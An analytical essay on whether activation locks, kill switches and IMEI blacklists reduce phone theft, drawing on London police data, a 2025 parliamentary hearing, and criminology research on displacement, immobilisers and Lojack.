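If a model made up 20% of snatched phones and 10% of phones in stolen bags (invented numbers), its ratio would be 2, meaning thieves picked it twice as often as chance would predict. The published chart subtracts 1 from the ratio to show the excess over chance, so this model would appear as 1 and an average phone as 0.

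The method relies on bag-theft victims owning the same mix of phones as everyone else, which is not quite true. According to the report, women are more likely than men to carry a phone in a handbag. A model especially popular with women would be over-represented in stolen bags, and its ratio would be too low.

The iPhone 5 had the highest ratio. The iPhone 5C and 5S came next, even though Apple launched both with iOS 7, which included the lock. Thieves may not have known about the lock yet, or may have found a new iPhone tempting enough anyway. Both models had been on sale for less than four months when the data ended, so this is weak evidence that the lock didn't reduce theft. It does suggest that a lock takes time to deter thieves.

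The ratio covers the whole 17 months and cannot isolate the effect of the lock. To do that, the team used a regression discontinuity, which fits the trend in daily thefts before and after a date, here the release of iOS 7, and tests for a break at that date. iPhone thefts first rose, as they usually do when new models come out. They then fell faster than the earlier trend predicted, and by the end of the data they were 3 to 15 a day below that trend. The difference was statistically significant, and no other phone showed the same pattern.

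Ruda, Bradon and Halpern (2014) wrote in *Stop Thief! How data can help prevent mobile phone theft* that iPhone thefts fell from about double Samsung thefts to about one and a half times as many in the 100 days after the release. Matthew Cliffe, a reader, pointed out in a comment that their chart used a different scale for each brand. By his reading, iPhone thefts fell from about 155 a day to 120 while Samsung thefts stayed between 40 and 50, so the ratio fell from roughly four to roughly three. The correction raises the ratio of iPhone to Samsung thefts, but the ratio fell by about a quarter on either reading.

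On Cliffe's reading, iPhone thefts fell by 35 a day, or 23%, close to the campaign's 24% for London. The trend accounts for all but 3 to 15 of those 35. Without the lock there would have been about 123 to 135 iPhone thefts a day instead of 120, so the lock's estimated effect is a reduction of 2% to 11%. Much of the remaining fall may be the end of the surge that followed the launch.

This is still the best estimate available, but Apple released the lock and two new handsets at almost the same time, and the comparison with other phones cannot correct for that. Samsung launched no comparable phone that week, so thefts of its phones cannot show how much a surge of this kind would have subsided without a lock. But the data end after less than four months, when many thieves and buyers of stolen phones may not have heard of the lock, so the long-run effect could be much larger.

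The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, also had intelligence that iOS 7 had lowered the black-market value of some stolen iPhones. Activation locks are meant to deter theft by lowering that value. The report attributes the drop to a greater perceived risk in stealing or handling the phones, but it gives no prices, so the size of the drop is unknown. Police work may have contributed. In February 2013 the force had begun Operation Ringtone, which increased patrols where phone theft was common and worked with recyclers and second-hand dealers to identify stolen handsets.

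### Beyond the campaign's cities

Officials in San Francisco, New York and London ran the campaign, so those cities were not a random sample. The Wall Street Journal later collected police data from San Francisco, Oakland, Austin and Seattle. According to 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities*, iPhone thefts fell by 11% in Oakland and 17% in Austin but rose by 32% in Seattle. DeGrasse's *Does the kill switch work?* adds that by the middle of 2015 thefts were well down in San Francisco and Oakland, but had returned to about their September 2013 levels in Austin and Seattle.

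Apple released the same lock everywhere on the same day, so something else must explain the difference between Seattle and San Francisco. More people may have bought iPhones in Seattle, or fewer may have turned the lock on. Gascón suggested that thieves were still willing to take a chance because Apple had not locked older iPhones by default and a locked phone might still sell for parts. Four cities are too few to settle the question, but their results ranged from a large fall to a 32% rise, so the lock's effect can't be read directly from any one city's figures.

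National estimates are no more reliable. Consumer Reports estimated from a survey that 2.1 million Americans had phones stolen in 2014, down from 3.1 million in 2013. It cautioned that the two surveys used slightly different methods, which could explain part of the drop. Its estimate for 2012 was 1.6 million. If all three estimates are right, phone theft nearly doubled in 2013, fell by about a third in 2014, and was still higher than in 2012, before Apple introduced its lock.

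A good part of that swing could be chance, because phone theft is rare enough that surveys find few victims. About 137 million Americans owned a smartphone in 2014, so 2.1 million victims would be 1.5% of them. A hypothetical survey of 3,000 owners would find about 46 victims, and random variation alone could put the national estimate anywhere from 1.5 to 2.7 million. The FCC's panel, using other data, concluded only that there were at least a million phone thefts a year.

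San Francisco has the longest series. In 2017 the district attorney's office announced that smartphone robberies had fallen by 22% from 2015 to 2016 and by 50% from 2013, as ABC7 News' *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco thanks to recent state law* (2017) reported. Combined with the campaign's earlier 27%, and taking that as the change from 2013 to 2014, this gives a rough index:

| Year | Smartphone robberies (2013 = 100) | What had changed |
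|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 100 | Opt-in lock from September |
| 2014 | 73 | Lock on by default from September |
| 2015 | 64 | California's law from July |
| 2016 | 50 | More of the older phones replaced |

More than half of the fall came before California's law took effect, so the law cannot explain all of it. The later fall could be partly due to the law, Apple's default, the replacement of older phones or a general decline in robbery. Separating these causes would require the trend in robberies where no phone was taken. Gascón also measured from the 2013 peak, which exaggerates the apparent effect, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one even without any intervention.

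The evidence that the law was needed was even weaker. The California bill's findings included a claim that 113 smartphones were lost or stolen every minute in the United States. Tom's Guide's *California Kill-Switch Law Based on Garbage Research* calculated that this would be nearly 60 million phones a year, equal to 44% of all American smartphone owners. It traced the 113 figure to an infographic by a company that sold phone insurance, which cited a security firm. That firm's data showed about 17 lost phones a minute among its customers worldwide, including phones that had slipped between sofa cushions.

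The bill also cited a 12% rise in smartphone thefts in Los Angeles in 2012. Tom's Guide notes that the share of American adults with a smartphone rose from 33% to 45% over roughly the same time, an increase of 36%. If Los Angeles followed the national trend, thefts per phone had fallen by about 18% before Apple offered a lock. The campaign that gave these bad figures for the size of the problem later announced that the lock had worked, although they do not show that it failed.

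### Why there is no Dutch study for phones

No peer-reviewed study appears to have estimated how much phone theft activation locks prevented. In *Crime opportunity theory* (2026), Farrell and Tilley, who strongly advocate security technology, review 50 years of research on making crimes harder to commit. They cite an American comparison in which theft of vehicles with factory-fitted immobilisers fell by 80% against a matched group without them, but they offer no similar comparison for phone locks. Their review mentions phone theft mainly as a crime that rose while others were falling.

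The way the locks spread made such a study difficult. Immobilisers reached different car models in different years, so van Ours and Vollaard could compare protected and unprotected cars of about the same age. Apple's lock reached iPhones everywhere at once, including older phones whose owners installed the new software. States without a kill-switch law couldn't serve as a comparison for California either, because the major manufacturers decided to apply California's requirements across the country, according to FindLaw's *Smartphone kill switch is here and already reducing theft*.

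A researcher could still learn a lot from police records showing whether each stolen phone had a working lock, and counts of locked and unlocked phones of that model in use. But comparing theft rates for locked and unlocked phones would miss some of the effect. If thieves avoid all iPhones because most have locks, unlocked iPhones are safer too, and the comparison would show no difference. Prices for stolen phones would be more informative, since a lock should lower a stolen phone's price even when thefts are falling for other reasons.

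Farrell (2015) was cautious about how long any gain would last. Patchy implementation, reprogrammed handsets, easy resale and international trafficking had weakened blacklists, and Farrell expected similar problems for a kill switch if its effect was not permanent. The continuing theft of phones in London since 2023 suggests this caution was justified.

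## Why are locked and blacklisted phones still stolen?

Thieves still steal these phones because buyers abroad pay for them. A blacklist works only on the networks that use it, and most of the world's networks do not. An activation lock stays on the phone abroad, but police evidence from 2025 suggests that more than half of the phones stolen in London ended up in use in other countries, so somebody was getting past the locks. London's police recorded about 64,000 phone thefts in 2023 and 80,000 in 2024. Thefts have fallen since, but the pattern of the decline suggests that police work contributed more than better locks.

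### How a blacklist works

GSMA's *Device Blocking and Data Sharing Recommended Practice* (2022) describes how an operator should run a blacklist, based on what most of the association's members already do:

1. The owner reports the phone lost or stolen. The operator confirms the caller's identity but does not ask for a police report.
2. The operator checks the phone's IMEI against its records of the customer's recent calls, and makes sure that no other phone on the network has the same number.
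3. Within an hour, the operator adds the IMEI to its own blacklist.
4. Every hour, the operator uploads its new entries to the GSMA's Device Registry and downloads those of other operators.
5. Each time a phone connects to a network or moves to a new area, the network looks up its IMEI and refuses service if it is on the list. Emergency calls still go through.

At these speeds, every participating network would refuse the phone within about three hours of the owner's call. But the guidance is not binding. And the register that networks check in the last step was originally meant to keep out unapproved phones that might cause interference, not stolen ones.

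### Where each step leaks

If every network followed these steps, a stolen phone would work nowhere and few people would want one. In *Preventing phone theft and robbery* (2015), Farrell asked why theft had continued through nearly 20 years of blacklisting, and found a weakness at almost every stage.

Some owners never report the theft. People with insurance usually do, because they cannot claim otherwise. An uninsured owner gains little from a block, which won't bring the phone back and mainly helps strangers whose phones might have been stolen next. Other owners report the theft but don't know the IMEI, so the operator has to find it. Nobody outside the industry had measured how often operators failed to block a phone after a report. In 2006 British operators promised to block at least 80% of stolen phones and to share the blacklist entries within 48 hours, and the industry then judged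 its own performance a success.

Criminals can also change a phone's IMEI. Britain outlawed this in 2002, but Farrell cites an estimate that between 5% and 8% of phones in use there had a false number. A false number is usually a copy of a legitimate phone's, so Farrell wanted networks to look for duplicates and block them, as Vodafone Ireland had done. The GSMA recommends against blocking duplicates because that would also cut off the innocent customer.

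Another reason is that dealers may not check whether phones are stolen. In 2010, 15 British recycling firms, said to make up 90% of the trade, agreed to check phones against a register of stolen ones, but Farrell found no sign that anyone planned to monitor the firms. One Canadian firm offered prices by post for 256 kinds of phone and tablet and seemed to take the seller's word about who owned them.

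The largest gap in blacklisting is its limited international coverage. By 2012 only eight countries had connected all their networks to the international database, and another 16 had connected some. The United States and Canada adopted blacklisting in 2013, so by Farrell's count a phone blocked in one country would still work in all but about ten others.

Coverage was still poor in June 2025, when Darren Scates, the chief digital officer of London's Metropolitan Police, told a House of Commons hearing on phone theft that the GSMA's scheme reached about 10% of the world's network operators (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). The share of phone users covered may be higher or lower. But Scates added that coverage was especially thin in Africa, the Middle East and most of the Far East, and those regions include the main destinations for phones stolen in London.

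Scates thought that blocking worked fairly well within Britain and that this was probably why most stolen phones now left the country. If so, the blacklist moved the resale of stolen phones abroad without doing much to stop the thefts.

### What a stolen phone is worth

Scates told the committee that a stolen phone sold on the street for £300 to £400, while a new one cost £1,000 to £1,300. About 80% of the phones that Londoners reported stolen were iPhones. Thieves may prefer iPhones, or iPhone owners may be more likely to report a theft.

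These prices are hard to square with a lock that works. Gary Davis, a senior director at Apple, told the same hearing that 91% of Apple's British users had Activation Lock in place. Take the earlier formula for a thief's average takings, (1 − p) × V + p × S, and set p at 0.91. Suppose generously that an unlocked iPhone fetched £1,000 on the street, as much as a new one costs. For the average to reach £300, a locked phone must have brought in

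S = (300 − 0.09 × 1,000) ÷ 0.91 = £231.

If stolen phones sold for an average of £400, a locked phone would have been worth £341. The quoted prices may apply only to the better models. Commander James Conway, who led the force's work on phone theft, put the street value of the phones stolen in 2024 at around £20 million, or about £250 each. At that lower average, a locked phone would still have been worth £176, so street buyers were paying a lot for phones that the owners had supposedly made useless.

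The risk of being caught did little to offset this. The radio station LBC reported that thieves took 587,498 phones in London between 2017 and February 2024, and that the police recovered 13,998 of them, or 2.4%. Particle.news' *MPs Press Home Secretary to Push Tech Giants* reports that about 1% of cases led to a charge or conviction. Conway had watched gangs in east London move from drug dealing back into phone theft, and agreed with an MP that the sentences for phone theft were lighter.

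### Where the phones go

Around the middle of 2024 the police gave Apple and Google the IMEIs of about 4,000 stolen phones and asked which countries, if any, they had reconnected in. Based on the answers, Scates told the committee that about 75% of stolen phones had gone abroad, with about 28% going to Algeria and 28% to China or Hong Kong. Conway, also drawing on the answers, said that about 75% of the *exported* phones had reconnected and were in use overseas.

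If both claims are right, about 2,250 of the 4,000 stolen phones (75% of 75%, or 56%) were in use abroad. But it is unclear how the police could know that a phone had left the country if it never reconnected. Their main evidence of export was that a phone had come online abroad, so nearly all the phones they counted as exported should have reconnected.

Two explanations are likely. Scates may have been counting contacts and Conway successful activations, since a locked phone contacts Apple's servers when someone tries to set it up, even if the attempt fails. Or both were describing the same result and one of them put it loosely. The second explanation fits a later police estimate, reported in the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*, that 78% of stolen devices connected to networks overseas.

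The share of stolen phones that reconnected abroad was probably between 56% and 78%. Sampling error is a minor concern, because a random sample of 4,000 would be accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points. A bigger limitation is that the sample could include only phones whose theft and IMEI the police knew about.

The trade is also concentrated. The Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* describes one network that sent up to 40,000 phones to China in 2024 and 2025, which the force estimated was around 40% of all phones stolen in London at the time. Other groups sent couriers through airports with a few phones each, often wrapped in foil to block their signals.

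### 80,000 phones or 117,211?

MPs also cite a much higher figure for 2024, 117,211 stolen phones. Both numbers come from the Metropolitan Police, and they measure different things.

The figure of about 80,000 counts thefts from the person and robberies in which the offender took a phone. The higher figure appears to count phones. The Metropolitan Police's *Freedom of information request reference no*, a reply to a member of the public, explains this kind of count. The count covers every phone listed as stolen property in any offence, including burglaries, thefts from cars and shoplifting, so a robber who takes two phones adds two to the total. The reply gives 105,536 phones for the 339 days from 28 February 2024 to 31 January 2025, or about 114,000 a year at the same rate, which is within 3% of the MPs' number.

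Enfield Dispatch's *Khan accused of ignoring phone theft after incidents soar in London* gives an even narrower third count of 70,137 phone thefts for 2024, which probably leaves out robberies. The Independent's *UK phone theft hotspots reveal where you’re most likely to be targeted* reports that police recorded 12,402 phone robberies in a year, and adding these brings the total close to the headline count.

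| Period | Thefts, probably without robberies | Thefts from the person and robberies | Phones stolen in any offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39,202 | – | 90,864 |
| 2023 | 52,428 | about 64,000 | – |
| 2024 | 70,137 | 81,439 | 117,211 |
| 2025 | – | 71,867 | – |
| January–August 2025 | – | 49,136 | – |
| January–August 2026 | – | 39,793 | – |

The narrowest count rose by 79% between 2022 and 2024, while the broadest rose by 29%, with its 2022 figure taken from the Local Government Association's *Backbench Business Committee debate on mobile phone theft* (2025). Snatching and pickpocketing may have grown much faster than other ways of losing a phone, or officers may have begun to classify more thefts that way.

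### Whole phones, parts or data

Katarina Zotovic, an analyst at the security consultancy S-RM, told the committee that thieves want a working phone, its parts, or access to the owner's data and bank accounts. The police, the companies and the MPs disagreed about how common each motive is, which matters because each calls for a different remedy.

Based on the reconnections, the police believed that most phones were resold whole. Apple emphasized the use of stolen phones for parts. Davis said the company had seen significant reuse of components that it believed came from stolen phones, and promised to share the evidence. Dion Price, chief executive of Trustonic, which sells phone-locking systems, estimated that only 7% to 9% of stolen devices worldwide went for parts. That October the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the home secretary that the companies had insisted on the parts explanation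 "without any evidence to support this assertion", according to Professional Security's *MPs ask for answers to mobile phone theft*.

The sample of 4,000 supports the police, but it doesn't track parts such as screens, because an IMEI belongs to the phone's modem. The phones that never reconnected would include any stripped for parts, along with those still in a warehouse. By Conway's figure, that group was about a quarter of the exported phones, so the trade in parts could be part of the explanation but not the main one. Parts may still give stolen phones a minimum value, since Price said that the screen of a top iPhone could be worth several hundred dollars.

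Apple has tried to reduce the value of stolen parts. Since iOS 18, released in 2024, it has tied a phone's main components, as well as the phone itself, to the owner's account. But Zotovic understood that a stolen part would still work in another phone, though less well, so it would lose only some of its value.

Access to a phone owner's accounts can be worth far more than the handset. In November 2024 a court convicted four members of a smuggling network who had also got into phone owners' bank and cryptocurrency accounts. Conway estimated that they took about £5.1 million from these accounts. At £350 a phone, they would have had to sell more than 14,000 phones to make as much. Neither a blacklist nor a ban on reactivating phones would prevent this, because the thief needs the phone only long enough to get into the accounts.

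Zotovic also argued that making phones less valuable might not reduce theft if gangs aim for a certain income. If the price halves, a gang with a target of £10,000 a week has to steal twice as many phones. Zotovic therefore wanted to make stolen phones worthless rather than just less valuable. No one at the hearing offered evidence that gangs work to an income target, and thefts in London have not risen since the locks improved.

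### The request to Apple and Google

In October 2023 the Metropolitan Police began asking Apple and Google to block stolen phones, which foreign networks would not do. Once an owner had reported a phone stolen, the companies would refuse to let a phone with that IMEI connect to their servers, wherever it was. Scates argued that a smartphone is only smart because it can reach these services, so a phone that could not reach them would lose most of its value, even in a country with no blacklist.

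An activation lock stops protecting a phone if someone tricks the owner into removing the lock or exploits a flaw in the software. A block on the IMEI would remain, but criminals could get around it by changing the number, as they can with the blacklist.

By the time of the hearing 20 months later, neither company had agreed. Davis did not dispute that Apple could do it. Apple already checks the IMEI, along with signs of fraud, whenever someone activates an iPhone. Davis objected that focusing on IMEIs would not affect the trade in parts, and that people posing as owners might have phones blocked maliciously. Scates replied that Vodafone saw no significant abuse of this kind on the British blacklist and could reverse a mistake. Davis also complained that the police sent Apple few requests about stolen devices, but Scates's force had been sending the IMEIs to the networks.

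Google answered that it already blocked stolen phones in another way. Simon Wingrove, a software engineering manager, explained that Android's factory reset protection requires the previous owner's credentials after someone wipes a phone. He conceded that people were still reusing stolen phones, and said Google had strengthened the protection in its latest version of Android. He regarded the IMEI and the GSMA's list as belonging to the mobile operators, so using them for cloud services would need agreement across the industry.

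The MPs had little patience with this. Martin Wrigley, who wrote a system for blocking lost and stolen phones at the operator Orange 30 years earlier, said that Apple and Google could close the gap left by foreign networks for phones of any age. Kit Malthouse, a former policing minister, argued that a stolen phone still belongs to its owner, so the companies should do as the owner asks. He also suspected a commercial motive, since victims and insurers spent about £50 million a year replacing phones stolen in London. Davis called this "a little unfair".

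The suspicion is hard to prove. The £50 million from London is tiny next to Apple's annual sales of hundreds of billions of dollars, though London is only one city. Farrell made a more persuasive version of the argument ten years earlier. The industry soon stopped criminals from cloning phones to make fraudulent calls, when it bore the losses itself, but progress against handset theft was slow when customers bore them. The same contrast appeared in June 2026, when Virgin Media O2 and VodafoneThree launched a kill switch for new phones stolen from their own shops, according to the Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran.

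The two technical witnesses doubted that a cloud block would be enough. Zotovic thought it would be a useful second layer but not a "step change". Price wanted a national register of every phone imported into Britain, so that the police could have any of them locked as soon as it was switched on. Trustonic stood to gain from such a scheme, but Price volunteered that when one carrier in a country adopted Trustonic's locks, thieves took six to nine months to notice, then started stealing its competitors' phones. Theft fell across the country only once all the carriers had joined.

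### What had changed by late 2026

In March 2026 Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, gave the industry until June to commit to making stolen phones unusable anywhere in the world. If it did not, the force would ask the government to legislate, according to its *Met warns tech firms to act now on phone theft*.

In June the force announced an agreement with Apple to share the identifiers of stolen devices and track whether the phones came back into use, which addressed Davis's complaint about missing requests. The force also said Apple had made a global change to its security system, but its announcement did not explain the change. Vibe 107.6's *Police push tech firms to make stolen phones unusable for thieves* reports that Apple had turned on Stolen Device Protection by default. This feature delays changes to passwords and security settings when the phone is away from familiar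 places, so a thief who has seen the owner type the passcode cannot quickly take over the account. According to the news site GMX, Apple had also fixed a weakness that let thieves reset stolen phones with illicit software.

By June 2025, 55% of users had turned on Stolen Device Protection. Davis had defended leaving the choice to them by citing his wife, who broke her iPhone's face-recognition camera and had to go home before she could unlock the phone. Apple evidently decided that the extra protection was worth the inconvenience.

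The police had asked for a different block. Apple had told the committee in writing that it was considering how to block phones by IMEI, but neither the June announcement nor the force's next announcement, in October, mentions such a block. Wrigley nevertheless said in the Newton Abbot Liberal Democrats' *2026* (2026), a weekly update for constituents, that the agreement was exactly what he had been asking for.

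The evidence that Apple's change worked is thin. IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (2026) reports that the change cut reactivations by 60%, but the police said only that "a significant number" of phones in a recent sample had not been reactivated. Rowley said that nobody had reset the vast majority of the phones stolen in London over the previous few weeks. That is too short a test, because many of those phones may still have been on their way to a buyer.

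Thefts did fall. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026), published in October, gives 39,793 offences for January to August, down 19% from the same months of 2025. If each remaining month matches either the monthly average so far or August's lower figure, the 2026 total will be between 56,000 and 60,000, below the 64,000 of 2023. The "four-year low" needs qualifying, because August's 3,963 offences were the fewest for that month since 2022 but still 20% above August 2022.

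The timing offers little evidence that Apple's change reduced thefts. Offences had already fallen by 12% in 2025. From January to May 2026 they were down 20.6% on the year before, a fall of 6,700. Subtracting those months from the January–August totals gives a fall of about 16% for June to August. If the new protection had begun to deter thieves by the summer, the decline should have steepened, but it did not. Thieves may need longer to learn that phones have become harder to sell, as some seemed to in 2013.

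The location of the thefts also suggests that policing contributed to the fall. Westminster, where the police concentrated their effort, accounted for 4,500 of the 6,700 fewer offences between January and May. Thefts there fell by 46%, compared with only about 10% in the rest of London. Apple's update reached phones in every borough, so it cannot easily explain a difference that large. The Metropolitan Police's *Met cuts phone theft by 10,000 offences following year-long crackdown* describes drones, fast electric motorbikes and many arrests in the West End. The gangs that steal in Westminster may be more sensitive to resale prices than thieves elsewhere, in which case the update would deserve more of the credit. Thieves do not seem to have simply moved to other boroughs, since thefts fell there too.

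However, thieves have changed their methods. The force's early data from 2026 suggest that, as locks have improved, more criminals are contacting victims and either posing as trusted organisations or making threats to get their phone passwords. Pikula's family encountered this tactic two years earlier. The police still want the government to consider a law that would make phone companies keep their commitments.

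## Which conditions decide whether disablement reduces harm?

Disablement reduces harm when it leaves offenders with no alternative that is nearly as rewarding. That depends on how much of a target's value the switch destroys, how many targets it covers, whether it is on by default, how easily offenders can undo it, what alternatives they have, and how determined they are. Immobilisers, which cut a Dutch car's risk of theft by about 40%, met most of these conditions once most cars had them. Blacklists destroyed much of a phone's value in Britain but little abroad, so gangs exported the phones.

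### What offenders do when a crime becomes harder

Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* starts from rational choice, the idea that offenders weigh the reward of a crime against its risk and effort. On this view, a blocked offender moves to another crime only if it offers about the same benefit without much more risk or effort. Many criminologists once assumed that blocking a crime merely moves it, which may be true if people offend because of their character or upbringing.

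A German law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets is a good test of whether thieves switch to other targets, because it was meant to improve road safety, not prevent theft. Once the law was in force, a thief had to bring a helmet to steal a motorcycle. Morgan and colleagues report that motorcycle thefts fell by around 100,000 within six years. Some thieves may have switched to cars or bicycles, but not enough to offset the fall. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that neither was a good replacement, since a bicycle is limited as transport and neither offers the thrill of a motorcycle.

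Criminologists recognise five kinds of displacement, in which offenders switch to another time, place, target, method or type of crime. An immobiliser works everywhere and at all hours, so a thief who wants to keep stealing cars needs either an older car without one or the key.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, tried to find out how common each kind is. Of more than 200 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or less rewarding, 102 allowed some check for displacement. Two reviewers recorded whether the results of each check were consistent with displacement. They also looked for the opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls among targets that the project did not protect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the counts.

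| Crime may move to another | Checks | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement turned up in only about a quarter of the checks, and diffusion equally often. (Morgan and colleagues present the 26% as a share of projects, but it is a share of checks, and many projects had several.) Diffusion was more common than displacement only in the checks for crime moving to another place, which made up almost half of the total. The checks on targets and methods matter most for locks and bans, and their results are less reassuring. Displacement appeared in 29% of these 129 checks and diffusion in 19%.

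Even so, about seven in ten of those 129 checks found no displacement. Some may have missed it, because offenders can move to places that share no data with the evaluators or to crimes that victims rarely report. Clarke and Weisburd repeat the criminologist Pease's warning that if some burglars turned to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing, the normal variation in crime rates would hide even complete displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating the percentages as a general guide.

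The table does not show how much crime moved. Guerette and Bowers could measure this in 13 of the studies, and on average those projects prevented more crime than they displaced. According to Morgan and colleagues, an earlier Dutch review of 55 studies found some displacement in 33 of them and complete displacement in none.

Motive largely determines whether a blocked offender looks for another opportunity, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. People who live off crime, or who need money for drugs, tend to look for one, while people who steal because it is easy tend to stop. A casual shoplifter who can no longer steal from the local supermarket is unlikely to travel to a distant one. Offenders also prefer targets and methods like the ones they know, so even determined offenders commit fewer crimes while they learn something new.

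Offenders can switch quickly when the new crime needs skills they already have. Between 1978 and 1981, a wave of fraud with cheque guarantee cards spread through Toronto and Quebec after banks relaxed their rules for cashing cheques. Clarke and Weisburd describe research by Tremblay, who argued that a few small teams were responsible and that most of their members were already professional credit card fraudsters. The wave subsided when the banks got better at spotting stolen cheques and cards.

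Professionals can also run out of alternatives sooner than casual offenders. Van Ours and Vollaard point out that thieves who sell cars mostly want fairly new ones, and that all fairly new cars had immobilisers within a few years of the European mandate. Joyriders could keep stealing older cars until those were scrapped, and replacing nearly all the cars on the road takes about 25 years. Yet immobilisers seem to have had the least effect on theft of the most expensive cars, perhaps because professionals were better at stealing protected ones.

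### How much the switch destroys, and on how many targets

A switch works best at a point that every offender has to pass. Morgan and colleagues note that all but the most organised car thieves need to drive the car away, so a single device can stop most of them. The evidence that security reduced theft from inside cars is weaker. A thief who wants a bag on the back seat can get in through any door or window without starting the engine. Similarly, an activation lock works only when someone sets up the phone, and screens, cameras and bank details can be worth money without that step.

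Disablement protects only as long as it is hard to undo. A thief can defeat a car's immobiliser by stealing the key, but has to steal a separate key for each car. A flaw in a phone's software may work on every phone that runs that software, so the effort of finding it can be spread over thousands of thefts.

Coverage and the speed at which it grows matter as much as strength. In the seven countries that Morgan and colleagues studied, immobilisers took between eight and 14 years to reach half of all vehicles, and in the meantime thieves could concentrate on the rest. Apple's lock came with a software update that was on almost 80% of iPhones within three months, although owners still had to turn the lock on. In England and Wales, police-recorded theft from the person, which covers pickpocketing and snatching, rose by 7% in the year to September 2013 and fell by 24% in the year after the update.

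Morgan and colleagues think the lock had an almost instant effect. The trends in most other kinds of theft hardly changed, which suggests that crime was not falling generally. But the 24% fall covers wallets and purses as well as phones, and is far larger than the 2% to 11% reduction in London iPhone thefts that was attributed to the lock in the first few months. Either the lock became much more effective during the year, or something else was also reducing street theft.

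Few measures would reach such coverage if owners had to seek them out. The average American household suffers a vehicle theft about once in 170 years, according to figures that van Ours and Vollaard cite. People tend to take precautions against rare events only after a loss, and they become less careful as the memory fades. A lock that is on by default works whether or not the owner is being careful.

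### Why hidden protection deters more widely

A precaution can also change the risk for people who have not taken it. If thieves can see who is protected, they can target someone who isn't, but if protection is hidden, they have to treat every target as possibly protected.

Hidden protection can spread its benefits in two ways, according to Clarke and Weisburd. One is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate their risk of arrest, and the other is discouragement, in which they decide that the reward no longer justifies the effort. Clarke and Weisburd illustrate deterrence with a fleet of 80 buses in the north of England. The operator put working cameras on two buses and dummy cameras on three, and vandalism fell sharply across the fleet. Staff had taken one of the camera buses round local schools, and the pupils were unsure how many others had cameras.

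Locks on most iPhones can protect even the few without one by discouraging thieves. A burglary project on a British housing estate had a similar effect. It replaced coin-fed gas and electricity meters with ordinary ones, but only in homes that burglars had already entered. Burglary fell across the estate, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of cash.

The best-known case of hidden protection is Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police turn the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. It does not disable the car. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had Lojack, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall. No sticker marks the car, so thieves are as likely to take it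 as any other.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack became available, while other crimes hardly changed. After Lojack arrived, the theft rate fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles. Those raw falls include the effects of anything else that was reducing theft. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three devices in a central city prevented one theft a year.

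The owner of the device received less than a tenth of the total benefit. The rest went to other people in the area whose cars would otherwise have been stolen. Buyers have little reason to pay for other people's safety, so Ayres and Levitt concluded that the market supplies far too few of the devices.

Five years after Lojack reached an area, typically fewer than 2% of cars there had it. To see how so few devices could matter, take the thief's decision as Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, sets it out. A thief steals a car if

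payoff × chance of success − cost of arrest × chance of failure ≥ cost of the attempt.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stolen car brings the thief 1,000, an arrest costs him 4,000 and an attempt costs 100. He fails 5% of the time with an ordinary car and 50% of the time with a Lojack car. The left-hand side is then 750 for an ordinary car and −1,500 for a Lojack car. If half of all cars have the device and a sticker shows which, thieves steal the cars without it. Without stickers, the average chance of failure is 27.5%, the left-hand side is −375, and stealing any of the cars no longer pays.

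At 2% coverage the sum barely changes, from 750 to 705, so the risk in a single theft cannot explain what happened in Boston. But a thief who takes 100 cars in a year has an 87% chance of taking at least one with a transmitter (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and its signal can lead the police to a workshop full of other stolen cars. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack led to the break-up of 53 such workshops, according to NBER. Arrests were also three times as common for stolen cars with the device as for those without, so part of the fall in theft may have come from locking thieves up rather than deterring them.

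Morgan and colleagues doubted that Lojack had started the American decline in car theft. In four of the ten states they checked, thefts had peaked before the device arrived, and in New York they had already been falling steeply for three years. The evidence for an effect is stronger in Boston, where car theft fell from 1986, the year Lojack arrived, while violent crime kept rising until 1991. By the end of 1989 the company had fitted only 35,000 devices in Massachusetts and south Florida. If every three devices prevented one theft a year, they would have prevented about 12,000 thefts a year, when thieves were taking about 130,000 cars a year in the two states.

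Lojack worked differently in Mexico, because thieves could tell which cars had it. From 2001, Ford installed the device for free in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which ones. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' theft records from 1999 to 2004 to compare thefts with their earlier trends. Comparing the four states with their neighbours would have been misleading, since thefts might have moved there.

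Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. In states without Lojack, thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year, so 18% of the reduction was theft that moved to other states. Thefts of other models did not clearly rise. That pattern fits a trade in stolen parts, because a buyer who needs a door for one model can't use a door from another.

The 2008 draft of the study found that displacement cancelled almost all of the gain. The 2013 version used a different statistical model and stopped at an earlier year. It deserves more weight because it passed peer review, but the difference between the two results shows how sensitive estimates of displacement can be. Both versions found that thieves went looking for the same models in other states. In the United States, where nobody could see which cars had the device, owners without it benefited.

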